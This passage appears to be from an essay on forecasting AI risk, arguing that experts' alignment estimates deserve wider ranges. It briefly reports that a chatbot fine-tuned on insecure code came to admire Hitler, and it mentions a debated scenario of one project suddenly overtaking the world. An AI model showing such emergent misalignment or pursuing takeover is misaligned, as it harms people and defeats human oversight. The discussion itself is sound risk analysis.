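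The usual correction to a specialist's forecast about capabilities is to allow for an earlier date, but errors about alignment have gone in both directions. Theorists overestimated how hard it would be to get a machine to say what people value, while few researchers of any kind expected that training a chatbot on insecure code would make it admire Hitler. These mistakes are a reason to widen a specialist's range of estimates rather than shift all of it towards optimism or pessimism. If a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent, that estimate may be several times too high or too low.

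Even a wide range of forecasts can be enough to act on. In a 2011 public debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson still thought it unlikely that one small project would suddenly overtake the world, but he called it "a small chance that's worth looking into" and said he was happy for Yudkowsky and others to work on it.
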